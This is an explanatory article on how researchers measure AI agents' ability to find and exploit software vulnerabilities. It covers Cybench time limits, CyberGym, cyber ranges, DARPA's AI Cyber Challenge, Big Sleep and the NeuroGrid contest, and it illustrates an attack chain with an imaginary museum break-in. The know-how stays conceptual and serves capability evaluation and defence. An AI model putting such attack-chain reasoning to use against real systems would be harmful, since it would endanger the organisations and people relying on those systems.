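# AI and software vulnerabilities: why quick finds came before long multi-step attacks

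## Bounded tasks, attack chains and human solving time

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read program code, run commands and look for flaws that would let someone break into a computer system. Defenders want to use them to find and repair flaws before attackers, who can use the same models, exploit them. Researchers mostly measure this ability by giving models tasks that people have also done and comparing the results.

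*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) found that AI agents without hints could solve security puzzles that had taken the fastest human team up to 11 minutes, but none that had taken longer. That limit no longer holds for the strongest models of December 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run. Weaker models still do better on short tasks than on long ones.

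### From a flaw to a protected file

An imaginary museum sells tickets through a public server, a machine that anyone on the internet can reach. The ticket page mishandles one unusual kind of order, and anyone who sends such an order gains control of the server. This mishandling is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also covers weak security procedures and internal controls. The unusual order is an exploit, an input or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve a result. If the software's maintainers do not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day.

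Control of the ticket server gives the intruder a foothold, meaning access to one machine or one part of a network. The intruder wants a list of what the paintings are worth, which is stored in an archive on another machine. Getting it takes three more steps. The intruder finds a staff password left on the ticket server, uses it to log in to an office computer, and copies the list from the archive, which gives that computer access. The break-in and these three steps form an attack chain, because each step depends on what the earlier ones obtained. Without the password, the intruder can't log in to the office computer, however well they understand the archive.

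Getting onto the ticket server would, by itself, be a bounded task, meaning a self-contained problem with one target and a result that can be checked immediately. The rest of the attack chain is less clearly defined. The server may hold thousands of files with nothing to mark the one that matters, and an attacker may spend an hour on the wrong file without seeing an error message.

### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

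A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs the commands in that text and feeds back the results. In the loop that Zhang and colleagues used, the model reads its memory and writes a response containing one command. The software runs the command and records the output, such as the contents of a file. It then updates the memory with the response and the output, and the next turn begins. On the museum's server, one turn might list the files and the next might open one of them.

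In that 2024 set-up, the model's memory held only the task description and the last three turns, so anything older was lost unless the model had copied it into its running notes. An attempt without hints ended after 15 turns.

The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls it a harness and includes checks and recovery from errors among its functions. Changing the scaffold can raise or lower the same model's test score, so the score measures the model and scaffold together.

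Models read and write in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a token budget limits how much text one attempt may use. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a limit of 2.5 million tokens for each self-contained task and up to 100 million for attacks on simulated networks. AISI expected that more tokens would help even beyond 100 million. The tester chooses the budget, so a run may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

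### Three kinds of test

A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a security puzzle with a hidden string called the flag. The solver finds and exploits one or more vulnerabilities to get the flag, then submits it, and a program compares it with the answer. Zhang and colleagues took 40 of these puzzles from four competitions, in fields such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from the finished product). CTFs are a natural place to start testing AI because the scoring is unambiguous and human results already exist.

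But a CTF is built to be solvable, so the solver knows there is a flaw to find. Zhang and colleagues added a solution script to every task to make sure it could be solved. In the safety documentation for its 2026 model GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI adds that CTFs test isolated skills along attack paths scripted in advance. They don't test the planning of a whole operation across messy systems.

Other tests have the agent look for flaws in real code. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes several. One, CyberGym, uses 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent gets the unrepaired code, about 1,100 files on average, and in the main version of the test a description of the flaw. It must produce an input that crashes this code but not the repaired version. CVE-Bench sets up web applications with 40 critical flaws from the US government's public catalogue, and a grader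 checks for any of eight outcomes, such as an unauthorised administrator login. Testers can withhold the description of the flaw to imitate a zero-day, or supply it to imitate a "one-day", a flaw that is already public but that many organisations have not yet repaired.

How much such a test leaves out depends on where the grading stops. Yan lists four steps: finding the vulnerability, reproducing it with an input that triggers it, exploiting it to run unauthorised code, and achieving something an attacker wants, such as stealing data. A success on CyberGym reaches the second step. A crash shows that the flaw is real, but the attacker must still turn it into control of the machine, and controlling one machine gets the intruder only as far as the ticket server in the museum example. The test sets are also selective, because they consist of flaws that somebody has already found, and CyberGym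 concentrates on memory errors that an automatic checker can catch.

A cyber range, a simulated network on which an agent can attempt all or nearly all of an attack, comes closest to testing the whole chain. AISI's range The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, and the agent begins with a foothold already in place. In the museum example, that would mean starting on the ticket server. Nobody defends the network. OpenAI says its own range lacks the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, and also lacks the clutter that builds up as people use a network, an absence that makes the right path easier to see.

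Range scores depend on how testers count success. A tester can report the average number of steps an agent completed, or end-to-end success, which gives no credit for reaching step 31 of 32. OpenAI ran each of its 13 scenarios 16 times and recorded a pass if at least one try succeeded. A pass therefore shows that a model can complete a scenario, but reveals little about how reliably it does so. OpenAI treats excellence on CTFs, CVE-Bench and its range together as "necessary but not sufficient" for a rating of High cyber capability.

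### How to read a time horizon

The simplest human measure of a competition task's difficulty is first solve time, the time from the task's release until the first human team solved it. In *Cybench* it ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First solve time is measured, whereas many difficulty ratings are only the organisers' opinion.

First solve time is an imperfect measure of task length. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, points out that it records the fastest team's time, whereas other studies try to measure a typical expert's. This makes tasks look shorter than most professionals would find them. Teams may also work through the puzzles in sequence, which makes some tasks look longer because the recorded time includes the wait before anyone starts them. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 could solve six-minute security tasks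 half the time, and that this task length was about a tenth of the published figure for software engineering. He thought his reliance on first solve times could account for a significant part of the difference.

That published figure was a time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed the measure at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, ran each agent about eight times on every task, and fitted a curve:

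p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time people needed for the task. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model that succeeds at hour-long tasks 50% of the time would succeed at 10- to 15-minute tasks 80% of the time.

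AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take human experts 16 minutes.

The 16 minutes are the human expert's time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon does not measure how long an AI can work alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon also depends on the success rate and the token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research put two later models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, at roughly three hours. That figure was for 50% success with two million tokens, so comparing it with 16 minutes without stating those conditions overstates the progress. AISI's estimate also applies only to tasks like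 the self-contained exercises in its suite. AISI timed people on just over a third of these and used expert estimates for the rest.

Human solving time depends heavily on who is timed. On one set of software repairs, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the programmers who maintained the code. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) measured AI's time horizon against the top 1% of human teams in a live competition, a much faster group than METR's contractors.

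Even within one study the error bars are wide. METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Long tasks are scarce, and AISI's suite has only six that take eight hours or more. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

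### Duration, steps and insight

Human solving time combines several kinds of difficulty into one number. Consider three tasks that each take a competent person two hours. The first is to search four hundred settings files for a password. The second has eight easy fifteen-minute steps, each of which depends on the result of the previous one. The third is a cipher, where the person spends an hour and fifty minutes finding the trick and ten minutes writing down the answer. An AI agent would probably search the files quickly, but it might lose track during the eight steps, and it would solve the cipher only if it found the trick.

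METR would not count the file search as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many workers could divide them. Even tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that the time humans need provides a common measure for very different tasks, but that some jobs that would take people extremely long are quick for an AI.

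Wang and colleagues argue that no single step count defines a long task. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of earlier results, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems over repeated interactions. They also separate the steps a task requires from the steps a run takes, because repeated failures can turn a task that requires 20 operations into a run of 80. In one of their examples, an office agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but its only effects on the outside world were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong colleague. It spent the last 81 turns waiting for a reply.

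Tasks also differ in the hardest idea they demand. AISI grades its self-contained security tasks by the expertise they require, from "technical non-expert" up to expert, on a scale separate from time. The longest puzzle in *Cybench* has a single target but requires several cryptographic insights, which no model could apply even when the testers named the technique. Sometimes the insight is about the chain itself, as with a real misconfiguration AISI describes that let an ordinary user reach other users' data through five linked steps. One model found the route for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought the route was "comprehensible but unintuitive". They could follow every step once they saw it, but a routine review would probably have missed it.

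These distinctions limit what the 11-minute result can support. Zhang and colleagues based their boundary on self-contained puzzles and suggested that agents stalled above it because they lacked insights that take experts time to find. This is evidence about hard ideas in bounded tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent with all the right ideas could carry out forty easy steps in a row. The agents of 2024 also had only 15 turns per attempt, which gave them little chance to show whether they could.

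## 2024: agents solve tasks that took human teams up to 11 minutes

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University built *Cybench* from 40 tasks used in four professional-level competitions: 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert. HKCert, the smallest competition, had more than 500 teams, and HackTheBox had 4,493. Sixteen of the tasks are about cryptography, and only two are about seizing control of a vulnerable program.

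The group tested eight models. Five were commercial: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, GPT-4o and o1-preview from OpenAI, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google. The other three, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model had one attempt at each task, without hints.

Eleven of the 40 tasks had first solve times of up to 11 minutes, and at least one model solved eight of these, or 73%. All 232 attempts on the other 29 tasks failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks, seven, or 17.5% of the total. No task had a first solve time between 11 and 20 minutes, so the agents' limit could have been anywhere in that range.

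The 73% counts tasks that at least one of the eight models solved, and individual attempts succeeded much less often. Zhang and colleagues write that most attempts at the short tasks succeeded, but their task-by-task results show that 31 of 88 succeeded.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leading score may also be inflated by solutions in its training data, which ran to April 2024. By then, all four competitions had put their puzzles and solutions online. This is less of a concern for the other models, whose successes came almost entirely on tasks that appeared after their training data ended.

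### Partial credit on a login page

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how close an agent came to solving a task, so Zhang and colleagues also broke each task into a series of questions, called subtasks, ending with "What is the flag?"

One example is MOTP ("multiple one-time password"), a website whose login page asks for a username, a password and three one-time codes. The site's files reveal the username and password, and a programming error lets a visitor get past the codes. An agent has to find and combine both flaws, which none of the eight models did without hints.

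With the questions to guide it, GPT-4o solved the task, answering four of the five correctly. It named the file that held the login details, but not the file that contained the programming slip. It then identified the faulty operator and the type of input that would exploit it, and retrieved the flag. However, the third question gives the name of the file that GPT-4o had just failed to find. The agent also had five turns per question, 25 in all, compared with 15 for the whole task without hints. GPT-4o's success shows that it could use the flaws once somebody had pointed it to them, but not that it could find them unaided.

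Scores for all eight models, with one attempt per task:

| Model | Flag found, no hints | Flag found, guided | Subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
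| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Each task counts for 2.5 percentage points in the first two columns, so most neighbouring models differ by only one or two tasks. The gap between o1-preview's subtask and full-task results is much larger. It solved nearly half of the subtasks, more than any other model, but found the flag in only four of the 40 tasks, with or without guidance.

Part of its lead on subtasks came from answering more often. It answered 78% of the questions and GPT-4o only 49%, but they were right about almost the same share of the questions they answered, 60% and 58%. The remaining gap between 46.8% and 10% fits the nature of the questions, since an agent can find out which file holds a password by reading the files but usually needs a working exploit to get a flag.

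### How far the set-up drew the line

Besides the limits of 15 turns and a three-turn memory, an agent could take in only 6,000 tokens at a time, or a few thousand words. The standard set-up also didn't use specialist tools such as decompilers, which turn a finished program back into something close to its source code.

Zhang and colleagues tried loosening some of this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Three attempts per task instead of one raised GPT-4o from five tasks to seven and left Claude 3.5 Sonnet at seven. Changing the scaffold had mixed effects:

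- Without written reflection and planning, both models did worse. In one puzzle the flag was in several pieces. The stripped-down agent found a piece and submitted it as the whole answer, while the standard agent noticed that it was incomplete and kept looking.
- With a live terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to eight tasks and GPT-4o fell to four. GPT-4o often left out the line break that makes a terminal run a command, and in one run it took eight more turns to add one.
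- With web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet again solved eight tasks and GPT-4o six.

Neither these changes nor a longer memory helped an unguided agent solve a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. When the agents could see all their earlier turns, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved six tasks and GPT-4o five, on one attempt each. That isn't strong evidence about memory in general, because runs this short give an agent little to forget. Guidance helped more. With the live terminal and the subtask questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 27.5% of the flags, including one in a task with a first solve time of 2 hours and 3 minutes.

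In November 2024, NIST (2024) published a better test of the set-up. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a part of the agency, had run the same 40 tasks with more generous limits. Each agent had 100 messages, a full record of its earlier steps, a decompiler and ten attempts per task. US AISI had also fixed bugs in some of the tasks. The models included o1-preview and the same June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the Stanford group had used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average success rate on a single attempt was 25%, up from 17.5%, and o1-preview's was 26%, up from 10%.

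Both models now solved tasks that had taken human teams more than 11 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a 20-minute reverse-engineering task in seven of its ten attempts, a 32-minute web task in four and a 75-minute exploitation task in one.

Extra attempts can't explain the 20-minute result. A model with a 70% chance per attempt would fail three times in a row less than 3% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed all three attempts in the standard Stanford scaffold. Something else in the new set-up must have helped. The decompiler is an obvious candidate for a reverse-engineering task, although US AISI did not test its effect separately. Extra attempts could easily explain the 75-minute result, because a model that succeeds once in ten attempts would fail all three Stanford attempts 73% of the time.

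US AISI isolated the effect of the turn limit by counting only the successes that agents reached within a given number of messages. A limit of 15 significantly lowered every model's solve rate. Cutting the limit from 100 to 50 lowered the solve rate of the newer, October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than 1%.

So the exact figure of 11 minutes depended heavily on the set-up. The models themselves were also limited. None of the four that NIST reported on solved any of the 16 tasks that took human teams more than 75 minutes, in ten attempts each.

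### Missing insights and failed execution

Zhang and colleagues attributed the limit to missing insights. Their main example is Robust CBC, a cryptography puzzle that took the first human team to solve it almost 25 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got one of the puzzle's four subtasks right, and the other seven models got none. In the paper's appendix on limitations, they also suggested that the best agents were short of reasoning and security insight "rather than execution ability".

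Their own records make Robust CBC a less clear example. In one unguided run, the standard agent listed 13 commands, mostly to find or reach the server that hosted the puzzle. It had not yet started on the cryptography, so this failure is little evidence about cryptographic insight. With the live terminal, the agent stopped a slow network search, narrowed it and connected, but still did not solve the task.

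The British AISI also found problems with execution when its staff helped the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tasks it had failed alone. NIST reports that in a web task the model sometimes suggested the right flaw, but it could not write a working exploit even after the staff gave it the correct strategy and an outline of the code. In a network task, it found every device and drew up a correct plan once it understood the problem, but could not carry the plan out. In a third case, which fits the Stanford explanation better, the model found two of three flaws but could not get past the cryptographic one even with hints.

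In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint test of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. On *Cybench* it solved 45% of the tasks in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. It solved every task that the other models had solved, plus three more cryptographic tasks. This supports the Stanford group's view, since a model built for reasoning improved where they had said insight was missing. o1 also kept solving tasks in longer runs, at message counts where the other models had mostly levelled off.

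Even so, o1 solved only four of the 25 tasks above 40 minutes. It solved two of them, with times of 42 and 75 minutes, on every attempt. The others were a 65-minute task, which it solved three times in ten, and MOTP, which it solved once. It solved nothing above 75 minutes. The comparison models solved two of the 25 between them.

The testers had adapted the agent to o1, which had trouble formatting its commands. But they thought a version better tuned to use tools might score higher, so the result is a minimum for what o1 could do.

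### Whose eleven minutes?

First solve time predicted which tasks the agents would solve. But the 11-minute figure depends on how the Stanford group reconstructed the times, and the four competitions kept different records.

SekaiCTF and Glacier automatically announced the first team to solve each task, so those times are fairly exact. HackTheBox did not list first solves, so Zhang and colleagues looked up the eight teams that had solved every task and used the fastest of their times for each one. If any of the other 4,485 teams solved a task faster, the figure for that task is too high.

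The figure for MOTP is partly a guess. HKCert's organisers announced that four teams had solved it 4 hours and 52 minutes into the competition. They had released a second batch of puzzles at the four-hour mark without saying which puzzles it contained. Because the organisers rated MOTP as easy, the Stanford group assumed it belonged to this batch and recorded 52 minutes. If it had been available from the start, the time would be nearly five hours.

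US AISI and UK AISI warn that times from different competitions may not be comparable, since team sizes and methods of recording differ. The results for o1 show how much this can matter. It solved a 20-minute task from HackTheBox on every attempt, but solved two 9-minute tasks from Glacier on only four and three attempts out of ten. In the original study, the agents also failed both of these Glacier tasks, though they solved its 5-minute task. A cut-off at 11 minutes across all four competitions is therefore rough, but a few minutes either way would not change the broad pattern that agents often solved the quickest puzzles and solved none that took human teams hours.

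A larger uncertainty, which Peters raised, is that the times come from the fastest team, not a typical professional. Such a team is probably practised at this kind of puzzle, and its members can share the work. NIST calls such times "a rough proxy for typical human performance". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a safety document from November 2025, Anthropic instead bases the difficulty bands of its security tests on estimates of how long one person would need. The easiest band covers tasks of up to an hour and a half.

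None of these studies timed ordinary security professionals on the 40 tasks. An 11-minute puzzle might take one of them half an hour or most of an afternoon, so 11 minutes of a professional's time is probably an underestimate of what the models could do on this kind of puzzle. The result also doesn't show how they would do on the rest of a professional's work, because competition tasks usually involve only a few files of tens to hundreds of lines.

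### From 17.5% to full marks

Scores changed little for the rest of 2024 and then rose quickly, most sharply in the second half of 2025. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, puts most models below 25% through late 2024 and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, at 82% in November 2025. Anthropic reports the 82% as an average over single attempts on 39 of the 40 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60% in the same comparison, but TakeOverBench, a site that tracks AI risk benchmarks, lists it at 55%, so differences of a few points mean little.

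Better set-ups account for some of the rise, but probably not most of it. Changing from the Stanford limits to US AISI's raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by about 8 percentage points and o1-preview's by about 16. The full rise, from 17.5% to 82%, was more than 64 points.

Training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. The puzzles and their solutions have been public for years, and Irregular warns that models may have absorbed them. To avoid this problem, the company keeps a private set of challenges. On the hardest ones, the leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. The models could not have learned these answers from public write-ups, so at least a large part of the improvement was real. Irregular attributes its results to better reasoning, training data and scaffolds, but does not separate their effects.

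In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, as transcribed in *Section 3*, reported that both Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on *Cybench* in single attempts. The test covered 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure problems, so the score does not establish that either model could solve all 40.

Leaving tasks out can also raise a score. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 89% on the 35 tasks in this comparison, up from 82% on 39 tasks. That is about 31 tasks solved instead of 32, so the score may have risen only because the four omitted tasks were ones the model usually failed.

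Anthropic concluded that *Cybench* is no longer informative enough about its strongest models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which hid a large difference in how well the two models developed exploits. For its later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported results on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

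## 2025: real flaws found in bulk, and contests with human teams

In October 2024, when the best models still failed most of the puzzles in *Cybench*, an AI agent called Big Sleep found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. Big Sleep is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Google Project Zero (2024), a team of vulnerability researchers. The flaw was a memory error that an attacker could have exploited. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release.

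In 2025 Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965 (The Record, *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*). This time attackers already knew about the flaw and were preparing to use it. Google Cloud credits both the agent and the company's threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers' activity, so the discovery is weaker evidence of what the agent could find unaided.

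Google later published a first list of 20 flaws Big Sleep had found in open-source software. According to Particle.news' *Google Publishes First 20 Vulnerabilities Found by Big Sleep AI*, the agent finds and reproduces each flaw by itself, and human experts check the report before it goes out. The list shows that the agent could find real flaws repeatedly, but not how many of its reports the experts rejected.

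The same problem affects the best-known result from bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The company XBOW is developing an automatic penetration tester, a system that tries to break into a client's computers and reports how it did so. Irregular cites XBOW's statement that its agent had reached first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform where expert researchers had long held the top positions. Outside companies judge the reports, which makes the result more convincing than a test XBOW had designed itself. But an agent can rank high by submitting a great many reports, and its rank doesn't show what share of them were false alarms.

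### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest in which teams had two years to build systems that would find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA (2024) reported that at the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. They also found one real bug, again in SQLite.

Seven of the 42 teams went on to the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from the organisers' records and the teams' code. Each team received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models, and its system then had to run without human help for about 143 hours. The systems worked on 53 challenges built from real C and Java programs. The organisers modelled most of the planted flaws on old ones but wrote them afresh, so that they could not be in any model's training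 data. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or misbehave, and it earned more points for a working repair.

In *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, up from 37% at the semifinal. They patched 43, or 68% of the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. (Some early coverage gives lower percentages because DARPA first put the total at 70.) The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time their follow-up bonus programme ended in March 2026.

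DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, meaning per success rather than per flaw. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each proof, patch, correct verdict on a bug report and correctly linked bundle of these as one success, so a single flaw could produce several successes for each of the seven teams. The teams spent $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws, including the work that teams duplicated.

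Zhang, Park and colleagues also tested how hard the flaws were to find. They ran a conventional fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks, for up to six hours on each relevant entry point. Without a language model, it found 34 of the 63 flaws, with 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs.

The finalists found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed, which Zhang, Park and colleagues credit mostly to language models. Some of these flaws sat behind complicated file formats, such as a PDF with an embedded form. Random changes almost never produce a valid file in such a format, but a model can read the code that parses the format and write one. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system only had to examine a recent code change and the code it affected, which greatly narrowed the search.

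Many of the systems' failures had little to do with finding flaws. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the final. Another produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, and gained most of that lead after its closest rivals had stopped. Zhang, Park and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Most of the teams had trouble keeping their systems running unattended for six days, which, unlike finding a single flaw, was not a bounded task.

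### CyberGym: from 17.9% to 83%

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce past flaws from a description. In the first full runs, agents had up to 100 steps per task, and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reproducing 17.9% of the flaws. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% with high reasoning effort and 7.7% with minimal reasoning.

By April 2026 the scores were far higher. Anthropic's figures, collected on the page *CyberGym*, run from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, with one attempt at each task. Anthropic used a better scaffold and larger budgets than the original set-up, which probably explains part of the rise. The flaws are public, so the models may also have seen them in training. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested four 2025 models for this and found no significant difference in performance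 between flaws published before and after each model's training data ended, but the same may not be true of the 2026 models.

These tasks take people well over 11 minutes. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. That study used different vulnerabilities, so the figure isn't a time horizon for CyberGym, but it suggests roughly how long such tasks take.

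The early agents had the most trouble when the known triggering input was long. On the tasks where it was longer than 100 bytes, about two thirds of the total, they succeeded only around 10% of the time. A longer input usually means the program checks more conditions before it reaches the faulty code, and the agent has to satisfy all of them.

GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws when given their descriptions, and 3.5% without them. Wang, Shi and colleagues then ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, with no hint that a flaw existed. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 separate zero-days by hand. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and seven zero-days.

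Crashes still have to be sorted to find new flaws. During the benchmark runs, the agents produced 759 inputs that crashed versions in which the developers had already repaired the target flaw. Only 35 of these still crashed the newest version of the program, and after removing duplicates the researchers had nine previously unknown flaws. Most of the other crashes were real failures, but they came from old bugs or from a bug that another input had also triggered.

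A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* by Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), covers the discovery, proof and repair of 920 real flaws in 139 projects.

### What makes a flaw quick to find

Big Sleep's published finds, the DARPA contest and CyberGym all involve open-source software. An agent can search the code for every place that handles a certain type of file, follow the calls from one function to the next and test a suspected flaw on its own copy of the program. It doesn't have to probe someone else's server to infer how the software works. XBOW is a partial exception, since bug-bounty hunters often test live websites from outside.

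The flaws also belong to familiar classes. CyberGym consists of memory errors, such as a program writing past the end of the space it has reserved. Decades of public reports describe what such errors look like and which missing checks cause them. An agent trained on these reports can search a large project for the same pattern.

The crash itself is probably the most useful feature. Testers build the program with sanitizers, extra checks that stop it as soon as it misuses memory and report where this happened. The agent learns right away whether an input worked, and a wrong guess sets it back very little. In one CyberGym run, the agent's first file caused no crash, so it added a single empty byte, and the new file crashed the program.

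Automatic confirmation also makes many parallel attempts worthwhile, because nobody has to know in advance which one will succeed. The models in the first CyberGym runs solved surprisingly different tasks. Together they solved 27.2% of the tasks, while the best single model solved 17.9%. Four scaffolds running GPT-4.1 together solved nearly twice as many tasks as the best of the four alone. The seven DARPA finalists sent 1.9 million queries to language models, at an average of about four cents each.

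Automatic checks are less reliable for repairs than for finding flaws, because a program can check that a patch stops the crash and passes the existing tests, but not that it fixes the underlying mistake. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave two coding agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a proof of each planted flaw and asked for repairs. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches hid the symptom, and others changed what the program did, including one that made an image library produce the wrong colours along edges.

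The finalists' own patches varied even more. Reviewers accepted 84% of Team Atlanta's patches, but only 32% and 23% of those from two other teams, which had submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. One team reached 100% by filtering its patches strictly.

This leaves work for the software's maintainers. The two agents' patches cost about $340 to generate, but checking them by hand took two person-weeks.

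### NeuroGrid, November 2025

These results provide little evidence of how agents compare with people, because people were not attempting the same tasks under the same time limit. In November 2025, Hack The Box, which runs a training platform for security professionals, held a contest called NeuroGrid that gave AI teams and human-only teams 72 hours to solve the same 36 challenges in nine fields. Of the registered teams, 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge.

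A "team" could be one person. In *Neurogrid CTF*, Legendary Queue describes entering the human-only event alone and finishing in the top four. The AI teams also included people. 0ca (2025), whose agent came fifth, describes the work in *Neurogrid CTF*. 0ca solved no challenge by hand but launched the agents, watched for those that gave up and urged them to try something new, and worked more interactively with the model on five challenges. The contest therefore compared people directing agents with people who were supposed to use none, and Hack The Box describes no check on whether the second group complied.

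The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. But across the whole field, AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human-only rate, averaged over the 36 challenges, according to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69.

The larger figure partly reflects who entered. More than half of the active human-only teams, 517 of 958, solved nothing, compared with 33 of the 120 AI teams. People who build and connect an agent before a contest starts are probably more committed, and perhaps more skilled, than the average entrant to an open competition. Comparing only the strongest teams is fairer, but it doesn't fully correct for this difference.

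The large speed advantage for AI teams is well supported only for the best teams. Hack The Box took the median solving time among the teams that solved each challenge, so teams that tried and failed don't affect the result. By this measure, AI teams in the top 5% were about four times as fast as their human-only counterparts. Among all teams that solved anything, Hack The Box gives AI teams a 43% advantage, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. Hack The Box also warns against dismissing AI speed "based on aggregate totals alone", which suggests that the two figures were averaged differently. SecurityBrief US also reports weaker results for less skilled AI teams.

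Three of the challenges were not solved by any AI team. Two required taking control of a vulnerable program, and the third required draining a simulated bank built on a blockchain. The organisers had rated one of the three only medium in difficulty. 0ca suspects that poor tools hindered work on the program-control tasks, because the debugger, which shows a program's inner workings as it runs, printed so much text that it filled the model's working memory.

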